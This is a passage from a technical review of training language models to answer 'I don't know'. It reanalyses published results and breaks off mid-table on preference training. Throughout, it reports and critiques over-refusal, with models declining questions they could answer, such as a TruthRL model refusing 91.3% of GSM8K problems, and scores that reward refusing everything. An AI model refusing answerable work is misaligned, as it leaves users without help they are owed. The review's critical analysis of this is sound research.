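R-Tuning-U, a variant, builds the labels without checking any answers. The model answers each training question ten times, and the entropy of its answers measures how much they vary:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of samples that give answer $j$. Zhang and colleagues ranked the questions by entropy and labelled the most uncertain half "unsure". This fixes the share of doubtful labels at 50% however much the model knows, so the accuracy level that separates the two halves changes with the model and the dataset. It also treats false beliefs in the opposite way to the standard rule, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has zero entropy and learns to say it is sure.

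R-Tuning-U had a higher average precision than R-Tuning in all six ParaRel comparisons but in only two of the six on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues also compared R-Tuning-U with a method that measures uncertainty at test time. This method samples ten answers per test question from the ordinary fine-tuned model, takes the most common one, and uses its share of the ten as the confidence. R-Tuning-U scored higher in all 12 comparisons, for example 64.69 to 48.34 for LLaMA-7B on in-domain MMLU. Its stated confidence was also closer to its accuracy in every case, and it needs no repeated sampling once trained.

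Zhang and colleagues found this surprising, because uncertainty measured on the test question itself should be more accurate than uncertainty learned from other questions. They suggest that learning to predict certainty changes the model's internal representations in a way that also helps it answer easier questions.

The test-time method was a weak baseline, though. Ten samples allow at most ten levels of confidence, so many answers tie. In 8 of the 12 settings, it ranked answers worse than the same ordinary model's single-answer probability, which takes no extra sampling. R-Tuning-U still beat that stronger baseline in 10 of the 12 settings, but usually by a smaller margin.

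It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the word "sure". R-Tuning's confidence score is a weighted average of the answer's probability and the probability of "sure". When Zhang and colleagues ranked the ordinary model's majority answers using only R-Tuning-U's "sure" probability, average precision was lower than with the ten-sample count in 10 of 12 settings. On in-domain ParaRel with OpenLLaMA-3B, it fell from 88.53 to 76.96. Part of that drop may come from judging another model's answers, but the result suggests that "sure" works best as a supplement to the answer's probability. Zhang and colleagues list the two-level confidence as a limitation and say that a stated number would be more accurate.

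### Later tests

Researchers now use the name R-Tuning for various labelling rules with "I don't know" as the target. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers per question and labelled a question unknown only if every answer was wrong. They trained the model on factual questions, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. It refused 91.3% of them, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% before training to 2.4%. It lost about eight right answers for every error it avoided, even though the labelling rule almost never labels a question unknown if the model would have answered it correctly.

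Most of the lost ability came from training on reference answers, not from refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions left the model with 16.3% of answers right and 83.7% wrong, so the refusals mainly replaced wrong answers that this training had caused. When Wei and colleagues trained the model on its own reasoning instead, with refusals for the unknown questions, it kept 79.5% accuracy on GSM8K and refused only 0.9% of questions.

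Many deployed systems also search for documents and put them in the prompt, which changes what the model can answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, applied R-Tuning to Qwen 2.5 7B and varied the documents. In their example, a model knows when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended but says "I don't know" after reading a passage about the monobob event at those Games.

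Zhou and colleagues measure over-refusal as the share of questions the model refuses among those it can answer from memory. With ten irrelevant documents, this share was 35.5% before any refusal training and 67.8% after R-Tuning, and they conclude that R-Tuning magnifies over-refusal. But on the same questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 18.4%, which leaves 14.5% right before R-Tuning and 13.8% after. The irrelevant documents had already kept the model from answering most of these questions correctly, and R-Tuning mostly turned its wrong answers into refusals.

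These outcomes, given as percentages of all questions, follow from the precision and refusal rates that Zhou and colleagues report. The last column is for in-context fine-tuning, which added irrelevant documents to the training prompts. The target was the right answer if the model knew it from memory and "I don't know" otherwise.

| Documents in the prompt | Untuned: right / wrong / refused | R-Tuning: right / wrong / refused | In-context fine-tuning: right / wrong / refused |
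|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 / 57.3 / 2.7 | 32.0 / 49.0 / 19.0 | 40.4 / 49.3 / 10.3 |
| Ten irrelevant | 10.7 / 53.0 / 36.3 | 8.3 / 20.0 / 71.7 | 33.4 / 24.4 / 42.3 |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 86.3 / 13.7 / 0 | 79.3 / 13.7 / 7.0 | 64.3 / 12.7 / 23.0 |

With irrelevant documents, R-Tuning reduced right answers by 2.4 points and errors by 33 points, which is worthwhile under most penalties for errors. The harm was clearer when one of the documents contained the answer. Right answers fell by 7 points and the share of errors didn't change, so the refusals brought no benefit, however heavily errors are penalized. The model had learned to refuse questions it could not answer from memory, and it sometimes refused them even when the answer was in the prompt.

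Irrelevant documents in the prompt led the model to answer fewer questions correctly. In-context fine-tuning reversed most of that drop by teaching the model to ignore the documents and answer from memory. But all its training documents were irrelevant, so it learned to ignore useful ones too. With a relevant document in the prompt, it refused 23% of the questions, and the share it answered correctly was 22 percentage points lower than the untuned model's.

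## Alignment for Honesty, a low threshold compared with graded labels

R-Tuning asked the model each question once, so it had no count of correct answers to use in its labels. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang and colleagues, posted in December 2023 and published at NeurIPS 2024) sampled ten answers per question. This let the researchers train one model on a yes-or-no label and others on labels that preserve the count, then compare the results.

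Alignment for Honesty trained Llama 2 Chat 13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions with a threshold of 0.1, so the target was a refusal only when all ten sampled answers were wrong. That threshold nominally corresponds to a penalty for a wrong answer that is only a ninth of the credit for a right one. The binary scheme in this comparison is therefore lenient toward wrong answers, and another scheme can look more prudent just by refusing more often.

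### How the honesty score works

Yang and colleagues compute three scores from each question's outcome before and after training. Over-conservativeness is the over-refusal rate among questions that the original model got right:

$$\text{over-conservativeness} = \frac{\text{right before, refused after}}{\text{right before}}$$

Prudence is the refusal rate among questions that the model got right neither before nor after training:

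$$\text{prudence} = \frac{\text{not right before, refused after}}{\text{not right before and not right after}}$$

The honesty score averages prudence with the share of right answers that the refusals spared:

$$\text{honesty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[\text{prudence} + (1 - \text{over-conservativeness})\big]$$

In the first section's invented example of 1,000 questions, the original model got 600 right and the trained model refused 60 of those, so over-conservativeness is 10%. Of the 400 questions the original model got wrong, the trained model got 10 right, got 150 wrong and refused 240. Prudence is 240 out of 390, or about 62%, and the honesty score is about 76%.

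A model that always refuses or never refuses has an honesty score of 50%. Refusing at random also gives about 50%, whatever the refusal rate, because it raises prudence and over-conservativeness equally. The honesty score therefore has an advantage over the hallucination rate, which a model can lower by refusing at random.

But the score still weighs errors against right answers. Losing one right answer lowers it in proportion to $1/N_{\text{right}}$, and avoiding one error raises it in proportion to $1/N_{\text{wrong}}$, where $N_{\text{right}}$ and $N_{\text{wrong}}$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers the original model gave. Avoiding one error therefore offsets losing about $N_{\text{right}}/N_{\text{wrong}}$ right answers, and the implied threshold for answering is the original model's accuracy. Llama 2 Chat got about 74% of the TriviaQA test questions right, so the ratio there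 is about 2.8. On a dataset where it got half right, the ratio would be 1. The score therefore rewards more caution on easier datasets, even if a wrong answer does the same harm on every dataset.

### Four labels for the same question

Suppose the model got a question right three times out of ten. The four schemes that Yang and colleagues tested turn this into different training text:

| Scheme | Right 3 times in 10 | Never right |
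|---|---|---|
| ABSOLUTE | A right answer from the samples | A refusal |
| CONFIDENCE-NUM | A right answer, after a statement of 30% confidence | A refusal |
| CONFIDENCE-VERB | A right answer, after a phrase expressing low confidence | A refusal |
| MULTISAMPLE | Ten examples: three right answers and seven refusals | Ten refusals |

ABSOLUTE, the binary scheme, uses the same kind of target for a question the model gets right three times in ten as for one it always gets right, so the training text contains no sign that the model is less reliable on the first. CONFIDENCE-VERB distinguishes them with six levels of wording, from least to most confident.

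The first three schemes use refusals as the training answers for the same questions. If a CONFIDENCE model refuses differently from the ABSOLUTE model, the confidence statement is the likely reason. MULTISAMPLE is harder to compare with the others because it adds refusals for every question the model missed at least once and trains on ten times as many examples.

All three scores ignore the stated confidence, so an answer that opens with an admission of low confidence counts the same as a flat assertion. The scores can therefore measure only whether graded labels improved the model's refusals, not whether the confidence statements help a user decide which answers to check and which to rely on.

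### What the schemes gained on TriviaQA

The table gives the scores on TriviaQA, in percent. The last two columns estimate the outcomes per 100 questions, using the original model's accuracy of about 74%. The figures for avoided errors are slightly high, because the prudence score excludes questions that the model answered wrongly before training and correctly after it. The model in the first row had no further training, but its prompt permitted refusal.

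| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Right answers lost | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.77 | 12.50 | 60.64 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| ABSOLUTE | 47.70 | 9.94 | 68.88 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| CONFIDENCE-NUM | 61.11 | 12.38 | 74.37 | 9.1 | 16.1 |
| CONFIDENCE-VERB | 58.91 | 10.68 | 74.12 | 7.9 | 15.5 |
| MULTISAMPLE | 67.72 | 15.89 | 75.91 | 11.7 | 17.8 |

ABSOLUTE lost fewer right answers than prompting and avoided more errors, so it was better no matter how heavily errors are weighted relative to lost answers.

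MULTISAMPLE has the highest honesty score, but whether it is the best model depends on how many right answers an error cancels. Per 100 questions, it lost 3.8 more right answers than CONFIDENCE-VERB and avoided only 2.3 more errors, which is a good trade only if an error cancels more than about 1.7 right answers. MULTISAMPLE leads on honesty because the score treats an error as canceling about 2.8 right answers on this dataset. If an error cancels one right answer, CONFIDENCE-VERB has the largest net gain at 7.6 per 100 questions, followed by CONFIDENCE-NUM with 6.9, MULTISAMPLE with 6.1 and ABSOLUTE with 5.2.

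ABSOLUTE also behaved much more cautiously than its threshold suggests, losing about 0.58 right answers for each error it avoided. If avoiding an error is worth one ninth of a right answer, as the threshold implies, the model would have done better by answering every question. This is probably partly because a question with no right answers among ten samples can still get a right answer under greedy decoding. The rest is presumably because the trained model can only roughly recognise which questions it should refuse.

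### Would a higher binary threshold do as well?

Every graded scheme refused more than ABSOLUTE did. An obvious alternative to grading is to keep the binary label and raise the threshold, which Yang and colleagues tried in an appendix. Both prudence and over-conservativeness rose with the threshold, and they recommend a higher one for users who care most about being able to trust the answers. A higher threshold could therefore match the prudence of any graded scheme, but whether it is a better choice depends on how many correct answers it would lose.

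Zhang and colleagues show that when two methods start from the same model and answer the same number of questions, two things determine the difference in their error rates. One is how much training improved the answers. The other is how well each model chose its refusals, measured by the share of refused questions that the original model got wrong, which they call distinguishing ability.

On TriviaQA, ABSOLUTE refused about 20 questions in 100, and the original model had answered about 63% of those incorrectly. The corresponding figures were about 23 and 66% for CONFIDENCE-VERB, about 25 and 64% for CONFIDENCE-NUM, and about 30 and 60% for MULTISAMPLE.

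This share normally falls as a model refuses more questions, because it refuses the clearest cases first. Even if a stricter ABSOLUTE model could keep the share at 63%, it would avoid 14.7 errors per 100 questions when refusing as many as CONFIDENCE-VERB, which avoids 15.5. When refusing as many as CONFIDENCE-NUM, it would avoid 15.9, compared with 16.1. A higher threshold therefore probably would not have matched either scheme, although the margins are small for single training runs.

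MULTISAMPLE's advantage over ABSOLUTE, by contrast, could come entirely from refusing more often. Under the same generous assumption, the stricter ABSOLUTE model would avoid 18.6 errors if it refused as often as MULTISAMPLE, which avoids 17.8.

The same pattern appears on Non-AmbigQA, a set of Natural Questions items with clear, unambiguous answers, which the models had not trained on:

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Refused per 100 | Share of refusals originally wrong |
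|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABSOLUTE | 30.98 | 9.80 | 20 | 76% |
| CONFIDENCE-NUM | 47.30 | 12.22 | 30 | 80% |
| CONFIDENCE-VERB | 51.11 | 13.62 | 32 | 79% |
| MULTISAMPLE | 64.73 | 24.37 | 45 | 73% |

The two CONFIDENCE models refused about 50% more questions than ABSOLUTE and were still slightly better at choosing which ones to refuse. MULTISAMPLE refused more than twice as many as ABSOLUTE and was slightly worse at choosing them, as a stricter binary model might be.

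Raising a threshold doesn't always help. *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2025), which uses a different training method, reports TriviaQA results for thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The model did best at 0.7 and worst at 0.9.

### The cut-off inside MULTISAMPLE

MULTISAMPLE has no explicit threshold, but greedy decoding creates an implicit one. If the model's sampled accuracy on a group of similar questions is $q$, a fraction $1-q$ of their training targets are refusals. By the earlier formula for greedy decoding, the trained model refuses when that fraction exceeds $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of equally likely openings to an answer. It therefore refuses when $q$ is below $k/(k+1)$.

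When correct answers all share one opening, the MULTISAMPLE model refuses questions whose sampled accuracy is below 0.5. When they split evenly among three openings, the cut-off rises to 0.75. MULTISAMPLE therefore behaves as if one error cancelled between one and three right answers, whereas in ABSOLUTE an error nominally cancels only one ninth of a right answer.

For the question with three right answers in ten, ABSOLUTE trains the model to answer, while MULTISAMPLE trains it on three right answers and seven refusals. A model that learned those proportions exactly would refuse under greedy decoding. ABSOLUTE with a threshold of at least 0.5 would be a fairer binary method to compare with MULTISAMPLE.

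A developer could see MULTISAMPLE's grading by sampling from the trained model at temperature 1. The model would then refuse this question about 70% of the time and only occasionally refuse one it is nearly certain about. This might help someone who draws many samples and counts the refusals, but a user who asks once gets a refusal or an answer with no indication of which was more likely.

### Questions at the two extremes

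The best evidence for graded labels comes from two sets of questions where it is nearly certain whether the model should answer or abstain. One contains 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the original model could not have learned about. The other contains the 1,000 easy questions described earlier, which the original model had generated and answered correctly.

On the 1,000 questions about papers, which the models could not answer, CONFIDENCE-NUM refused 87.30% and ABSOLUTE refused 34.20%. On the 1,000 easy questions, which they could answer, CONFIDENCE-NUM refused 5.10% and ABSOLUTE refused 8.00%.

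Changing the threshold can't easily produce this result. Raising ABSOLUTE's threshold would add refusals to its training data and probably make the model refuse more on both sets. The graded scheme changed the refusal rate in the right direction on each set, so it does better than ABSOLUTE however heavily errors are penalized.

ABSOLUTE fails on the questions about papers because the rule it learned for refusing carries over poorly to a new kind of question, not because of its threshold. The original model's sampled accuracy on these questions would be close to zero, so any threshold would label them unknown. ABSOLUTE had learned to refuse trivia questions with accuracy that low, yet it still answered about two thirds of the questions about papers.

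Stating a confidence may help the model refuse more of the unknown questions and fewer of the easy ones because it has to order questions by how well it knows them to write the right percentage. An unknown paper would then fall below the bottom of the scale. ABSOLUTE instead trains the model to answer barely familiar questions the same way as very familiar ones. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation. The confidence statement in CONFIDENCE-NUM also changes how the answers begin, which can shift the cut-off under greedy decoding, but that shift alone would not produce both changes in refusals.

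CONFIDENCE-NUM lost more right answers than ABSOLUTE on TriviaQA. Since it lost fewer on the easy questions, the extra losses were probably mostly on partly known questions.

### Guessing among four options

Multiple-choice questions break the link between sampled accuracy and knowledge. After training only on TriviaQA, the models rarely refused MMLU's four-option questions. CONFIDENCE-VERB's prudence was 2.60% and MULTISAMPLE's was 9.53%. Yang and colleagues then added MMLU questions to the training data:

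| Method on MMLU | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONFIDENCE-VERB | 2.60 | 1.03 | 50.79 |
| CONFIDENCE-VERB with MMLU data | 14.64 | 5.30 | 54.67 |
| MULTISAMPLE | 9.53 | 4.15 | 52.69 |
| MULTISAMPLE with MMLU data | 78.95 | 44.61 | 67.17 |

Most of the gap comes from the two schemes' cut-offs. With a one-in-ten threshold, nearly every question the model guesses blindly counts as known, so CONFIDENCE-VERB trains it to answer these questions with low confidence. MULTISAMPLE replaces three quarters of the guesses with refusals, so the model refuses under greedy decoding.

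CONFIDENCE-VERB may therefore have done better on MMLU than its prudence score suggests. If it expressed low confidence before guessing, as its training data did, it would have given users a useful warning, but those answers still count as failures to refuse in the prudence score.

MULTISAMPLE refused nearly half of the questions that the original model had got right, an over-conservativeness of 44.61%. This is less alarming than it looks, because some of those right answers were lucky guesses. The original model got about 47% of MMLU questions right. If it knew some answers and guessed blindly at the rest, it knew about 29% and got another 18% by luck. A model that refused only the questions it had been guessing on would have a prudence of 100% and an over-conservativeness of about 37%.

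The same simplification allows a rough estimate of the real loss. The trained model refused about 79% of the questions that stayed wrong, and it would presumably have refused lucky guesses at a similar rate, since it can't distinguish them from wrong guesses. That would account for about 29 of the 45 points of over-conservativeness. The remaining 15 or so would be questions the model really knew, about a quarter of all those it knew in this test. This is only an illustration, because real models are often somewhere between knowing and guessing, for example when they can rule out two options.

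MULTISAMPLE with MMLU data lost about 21 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 42 errors. That is two errors avoided for each right answer lost, a better ratio than on TriviaQA. Refusing to guess is a success if the goal is to measure the model's knowledge, but on a test with no penalty for wrong answers, it gives up a one-in-four chance of a point.

### Later comparisons of graded and binary training

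*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) tested another form of grading. The researchers sampled five answers per question from Llama 3.2 3B and had a larger model grade them. Every training question kept its reference answer, but if none of the five samples was right, the researchers appended a special marker meaning "I don't know" to that answer. The trained model therefore always gives an answer and can flag it as doubtful.

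The grading is in the weight of each example. If $s$ is the share of right samples, the example's contribution to the training loss has the weight

$$w = \frac{5s+1}{6}$$

A question the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one it never gets right has a weight of 1/6. The control model trained on the same text with every example weighted 1. Both models therefore use the same binary cut-off, but only the weighted model also uses the count of correct answers.

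Graded weights roughly halved over-refusal, the share of right answers that the model flagged. On HaluEval, it was 11.4% with graded weights and 22.3% with equal ones. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it was 21.6% and 41.8%, and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, it was 3.7% and 8.0%. The flags were also more often justified with graded weights. The researchers conclude that graded weights give a better balance between accuracy and expressing uncertainty.

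But the graded weights also made the model flag fewer answers. In the HaluEval training data, 48% of the questions carried the "I don't know" marker. Since each had the lowest possible weight, together they made up only about 19% of the total training weight. Giving the marker less weight in training makes a model use it less often, even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

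The reported rates and the paper's combined score are enough to solve for the outcomes. Here they are per 100 test questions, rounded, where "right" and "wrong" refer to the answers without a flag:

| Dataset | Graded weights: right / wrong / flagged | Equal weights: right / wrong / flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 26 / 31 / 43 | 24 / 18 / 58 |
| MedQA | 15 / 40 / 45 | 12 / 25 / 63 |
| SciQ | 60 / 29 / 11 | 60 / 22 / 19 |

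If a flag counts as a refusal and an error cancels one right answer, equal weights are better on all three datasets. On HaluEval, they lost about 2 right answers but left about 13 fewer errors without a warning. On SciQ, they lost less than 1 right answer but left about 7 fewer errors. The graded model looks better on over-refusal mainly because it was less cautious. Its flags might still be more accurate at equal coverage, but these results don't show that.

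The comparison with R-Tuning in the same paper has this problem too. On HaluEval, R-Tuning flagged half of its right answers, far more than the graded model's 11.4%. Of every 100 answers, it also flagged about 78 and left only 7 errors without a warning, while the graded model left 31.

MULTISAMPLE also has conflicting targets, because it pairs the same question with both answers and refusals. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) avoids this by labelling each sampled answer instead. The model writes an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and a second model groups ten such answers by meaning. The reward favours "sure" if at least five of the ten share the answer's meaning, and "unsure" otherwise. For a question with seven answers of "Paris" and three of "Lyon", the model learns to write "sure" after "Paris" and "unsure" after "Lyon".

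They trained on ParaRel and compared this method with reinforcement learning that used one uncertainty label per question. Their main score combines how well the model keeps its right answers with how well it abstains on questions it would get wrong. On the training domain, labelling each answer made little difference for Llama 3 8B (74.3 against 73.9) and was worse for Qwen 2.5 7B (76.6 against 79.0). On three other datasets, it scored higher for both models, by 3.6 to 11.8 points.

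Some of this gain may have come from better answers. An and Xu also rewarded correctness, and the share of ParaRel questions that Llama answered correctly rose from 48.8% before training to 59.4%, even though it could now abstain. On TriviaQA, Llama answered 61.7% of questions correctly with labels for each answer and 47.3% with labels for each question. Without a comparison at equal coverage, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better-chosen abstentions.

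*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses a procedure that would separate the two. The researchers count the questions a model chose to answer, then select the same number using a confidence score. Both selections have the same coverage, so any difference in accuracy comes from which questions were in each. For the schemes in *Alignment for Honesty*, the equivalent test would adjust ABSOLUTE's threshold until its model refused as many questions as each graded model.

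However, graded confidence doesn't always do better when researchers tune the cut-off. *BARREL* (2025) trained reasoning models with a reward for abstaining and compared them with two confidence-based alternatives. In one, the model stated its confidence in each answer. In the other, a separate predictor estimated whether the answer was right. Both alternatives replaced an answer with "I don't know" when its confidence fell below a tuned threshold, but the models trained to abstain still did better.

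Both confidence measures were severely overconfident, though tuning the threshold can correct for that as long as the scores rank the answers well. The alternatives also used a model trained without the abstention reward, so some of BARREL's advantage may have come from giving better answers. Zhang and colleagues held coverage fixed and found that better answers were the main advantage of abstention training over strong confidence measures.

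Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, use the count without writing any refusals. They sample 20 answers per question and train a small added component to predict the share that will be right before the model starts to answer. The training minimises the squared difference between the prediction $\hat{c}$ and the sampled accuracy $a$:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{c}_i - a_i)^2$$

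For questions that look alike to the model, the best prediction is their average sampled accuracy. If that average is 0.3, the model learns to output 0.3. A model trained with MULTISAMPLE would instead learn to refuse 70% of the time, and with greedy decoding it would refuse every time. The original model's parameters stay frozen, and a developer can choose the threshold after training.

Counting right answers requires a reference answer for every question, so Ni and colleagues first train the component on agreement alone, measured as the share of samples that match the greedy answer. With only this training, the component would assign high confidence to wrong answers that the model gives consistently, so they then correct its predictions using a smaller set of questions with reference answers. With more than 560,000 questions in the first stage, 1,000 questions with reference answers were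 enough to reach about 98% of the performance they got from using reference answers for the whole set.

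## The Idk dataset, ten right answers out of ten

The binary scheme in *Alignment for Honesty* taught a model to refuse only the questions it got wrong ten times out of ten. Cheng and colleagues, who posted their paper in January 2024 and published it at ICML that July, chose the opposite extreme. Their model was supposed to answer only if all ten sampled answers were right, so a question it got right nine times in ten counted as unknown. As calculated earlier, this test in effect counts one error as heavily as about 14 right answers.

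### Building the dataset

Cheng and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B Chat and the 87,622 training questions in TriviaQA. They sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1, drawing each token only from the most probable candidates that together held 90% of the probability. Excluding unlikely tokens makes it somewhat more likely that all ten answers are right when the right answer is the model's most probable one.

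A program graded each response by checking whether it contained the reference answer, a method that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on part of TriviaQA. A strict threshold makes grading mistakes more harmful, because wrongly rejecting one answer in ten is enough to label a known question as unknown.

The targets follow the usual method, with a fixed refusal that begins "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". The "Idk" dataset (short for "I don't know") has 78,899 questions for training and 8,763 for validation. Cheng and colleagues built a test set in the same way from 11,313 other TriviaQA questions, so each test question has a label based on ten answers from the original model. When a question counted as known only if all ten answers were right, 45.05% of the test questions were known and 54.95% unknown.

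### The four quadrants and the truthful rate

After training, each test question falls into one of four "knowledge quadrants". Here are the results of supervised fine-tuning on the Idk dataset:

| Quadrant | What the model did | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Answered correctly | 28.57% |
| Known unknowns | Refused a question labelled unknown | 46.19% |
| Unknown knowns | Refused a question labelled known | 19.24% |
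| Unknown unknowns | Answered wrongly | 6.00% |

The truthful rate, the main score in the paper, is the sum of the first two rows, or 74.75%.

The labels affect scoring only when the model refuses to answer. A refusal counts as right only if the question is labelled unknown. If the model answers, the program checks the answer itself, so a right answer to a question labelled unknown still counts as a known known. A question that the original model got right nine times in ten is labelled unknown, so refusing it always counts as truthful, while answering it counts as truthful only about 90% of the time. Such refusals are counted as known unknowns, so the scores don't show how many right answers the model lost by refusing.

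### What the refusals cost

The trained model answered 34.57% of the questions and got about 83% of those right, which is 35% coverage at 17% risk.

Questions labelled known made up 45.05% of the test set, and the model had answered each of them correctly ten times out of ten. It still refused 43% of them, or 19.24% of the test set. It refused 84% of the questions labelled unknown, which made up the other 54.95%, and these refusals came to 46.19% of the test set.

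Nearly all of those refusals lost a right answer. Even if the original model would have got every refused "unknown" question wrong, refusing avoided only 2.4 errors for each right answer lost. The true ratio must be lower, since many of the questions labelled unknown were partly known.

The share of questions labelled known was 45.05%. The original model's accuracy was presumably higher, because it would also have got some of the partly known questions right. Later researchers have quoted the difference between 45.05% and 28.57% as a fall in accuracy, which therefore understates how many right answers were lost in training.

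We can roughly estimate the original model's accuracy. If the trained model was always right on the known questions it answered, it also got about a third of its answers to "unknown" questions right. It probably answered the ones where its confidence was highest, so the original model would have got less than a third of all the "unknown" questions right. That puts the original model's overall accuracy between 45% and about 63%. If each error cancels one right answer, the trained model scores 22.6 per 100 questions. A model that answered every question would need an accuracy of 61.3% to match that, which is near the top of the estimated range, so the training was probably an improvement under this scoring.

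The trained model does badly when wrong answers carry a heavier penalty. It gave 4.8 right answers for each wrong one, so anyone who thinks an error cancels more than 4.8 right answers would be better off with a model that refuses every question. A ten-in-ten threshold makes sense for these same people, but here too, training on strict labels did not produce an equally strict model.

### Larger models and borrowed labels

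Cheng and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with larger versions of Llama 2 Chat, each with its own labels. They also fine-tuned the 7B model on labels that they had made by sampling two other models of similar size, Mistral 7B Instruct and Baichuan 2 7B Chat. The table gives the outcomes in percent:

| Trained model | Source of labels | Right | Wrong | Rightly refused | Wrongly refused | Accuracy when answering |
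|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Itself | 28.57 | 6.00 | 46.19 | 19.24 | 83 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mistral | 18.35 | 3.31 | 50.65 | 27.68 | 85 |
| Llama 2 7B | Baichuan | 8.85 | 1.71 | 53.07 | 36.37 | 84 |
| Llama 2 13B | Itself | 33.92 | 7.20 | 41.43 | 17.45 | 82 |
| Llama 2 70B | Itself | 57.78 | 8.66 | 22.68 | 10.78 | 87 |

The truthful rate fell from 74.75% to 69.00% when the labels came from Mistral instead of the model being trained, and to 61.92% when they came from Baichuan. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the labels have to come from the model being trained. They also note that the Mistral and Baichuan datasets contained many refusals, which made the model refuse more. The experiment therefore changed both the number of refusals in the training data and which model's knowledge they reflected.

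The accuracy column helps to separate the two. A model that refuses more should become more accurate on the questions it still answers, as long as it refuses the most doubtful ones first. With Baichuan's labels, coverage fell from 35% to 11%, but accuracy rose by only about one point. The model with its own labels would have done about as well by refusing, at random, two thirds of the questions it answered. So the borrowed labels probably made the model worse at choosing which questions to refuse, as well as more cautious. This resembles what Kang and colleagues found when they assigned refusals to training questions at random.

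The larger models had higher truthful rates, 75.35% at 13B and 80.55% at 70B. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models are better at distinguishing questions they can answer from those they can't. That may be true, but larger models can also answer more questions correctly, which raises the truthful rate even if they are no better at making that distinction.

### Does a higher threshold make the model more truthful?

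Cheng and colleagues also made a dataset for each of the ten possible thresholds, from 0.1 to 1.0, and fine-tuned a model on each one. As the threshold rose, the share of right answers fell, but the share of right refusals and the truthful rate both rose. They conclude that a high threshold makes the model more truthful by helping it distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, while a low threshold makes it more helpful.

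Whether this follows depends on how they labelled the test questions. The paper doesn't state whether the test labels stayed the same, but its definitions imply that they changed with the threshold. Different thresholds "will result in different Idk datasets", the test set is part of the dataset, and a refusal counts as right if the dataset marks the question unknown. The name of the test file in the accompanying code repository, OpenMOSS's *Say-I-Dont-Know*, also includes the threshold.

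If the labels move, a higher threshold can raise the truthful rate without any improvement in the model. Suppose a model with the 1,000 invented questions from the earlier example sorts them perfectly, refusing every question below its training threshold and answering the rest. The table gives its truthful rate under three ways of labelling the test questions, along with its score if one error cancels one right answer:

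| Training threshold | Test labels move with it | Test labels fixed at 0.5 | Test labels fixed at 1.0 | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 250 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 360 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 250 |
| Above 1 (refuse everything) | 100% | 50% | 75% | 0 |

When the labels change with the threshold, a model that sorts questions perfectly never refuses a known one, so its truthful rate is 100% minus its share of wrong answers. The truthful rate then has the same flaw as the hallucination rate, because refusing everything gives the best possible score. A threshold above 1 would label every question unknown, and a model that never answered would be 100% truthful. Cheng and colleagues built such a training set, made up entirely of refusals, for another experiment and describe its threshold as 1.1.

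Keeping the test labels fixed would not make the comparison fair either, because labels set at a given threshold, whether 1.0 or 0.5, favour the model trained at that threshold. A rising truthful rate is therefore weak evidence that strict thresholds make a model better at recognising what it knows.

Another result in the paper suggests that a higher threshold doesn't make the model better at telling known questions from unknown ones. Cheng and colleagues computed an F1 score for refusals, which combines the share of refusals that were on unknown questions with the share of unknown questions that the model refused. They also computed a similar score for answers. As the threshold rose, the refusal score went up and the answer score went down. Better recognition should tend to raise both scores, but this pattern is what would happen if unknown questions just became more common.

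A fairer comparison would use the shares of right and wrong answers, which don't depend on the labels, and a stated penalty for an error.

### Recovering answers with preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model only examples of responses to imitate, with none to avoid. Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce the wrongful refusals by training on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected.

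The model was first fine-tuned on half of the Idk dataset, then used to generate several responses to each question in the other half. Each preference pair favored a right answer over a refusal if the question was known, and a refusal over a wrong answer if it was unknown. A question still counted as known only if the model had answered it correctly ten times out of ten, so the pairs taught the model to prefer refusing even on questions it usually got right.

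Their main method for learning from these pairs was direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model in training assigns probability $\pi$, and the fine-tuned model it started from assigns $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. $\beta$, here 0.1, controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

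They also used the pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses. In best-of-ten sampling, the fine-tuned model generates ten responses and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. In PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, the reward model's scores guide further training. The table compares these methods with prompting, fine-tuning and Idk-HIR, which is described below. Each cell gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, the percentage rightly refused and the truthful rate.

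| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.36 / 29.58 / 66.93 | 19.75 / 41.72 / 61.47 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.57 / 46.19 / 74.75 | 15.93 / 53.99 / 69.92 |
| DPO | 39.30 / 38.59 / 77.89 | 20.91 / 45.60 / 66.51 |
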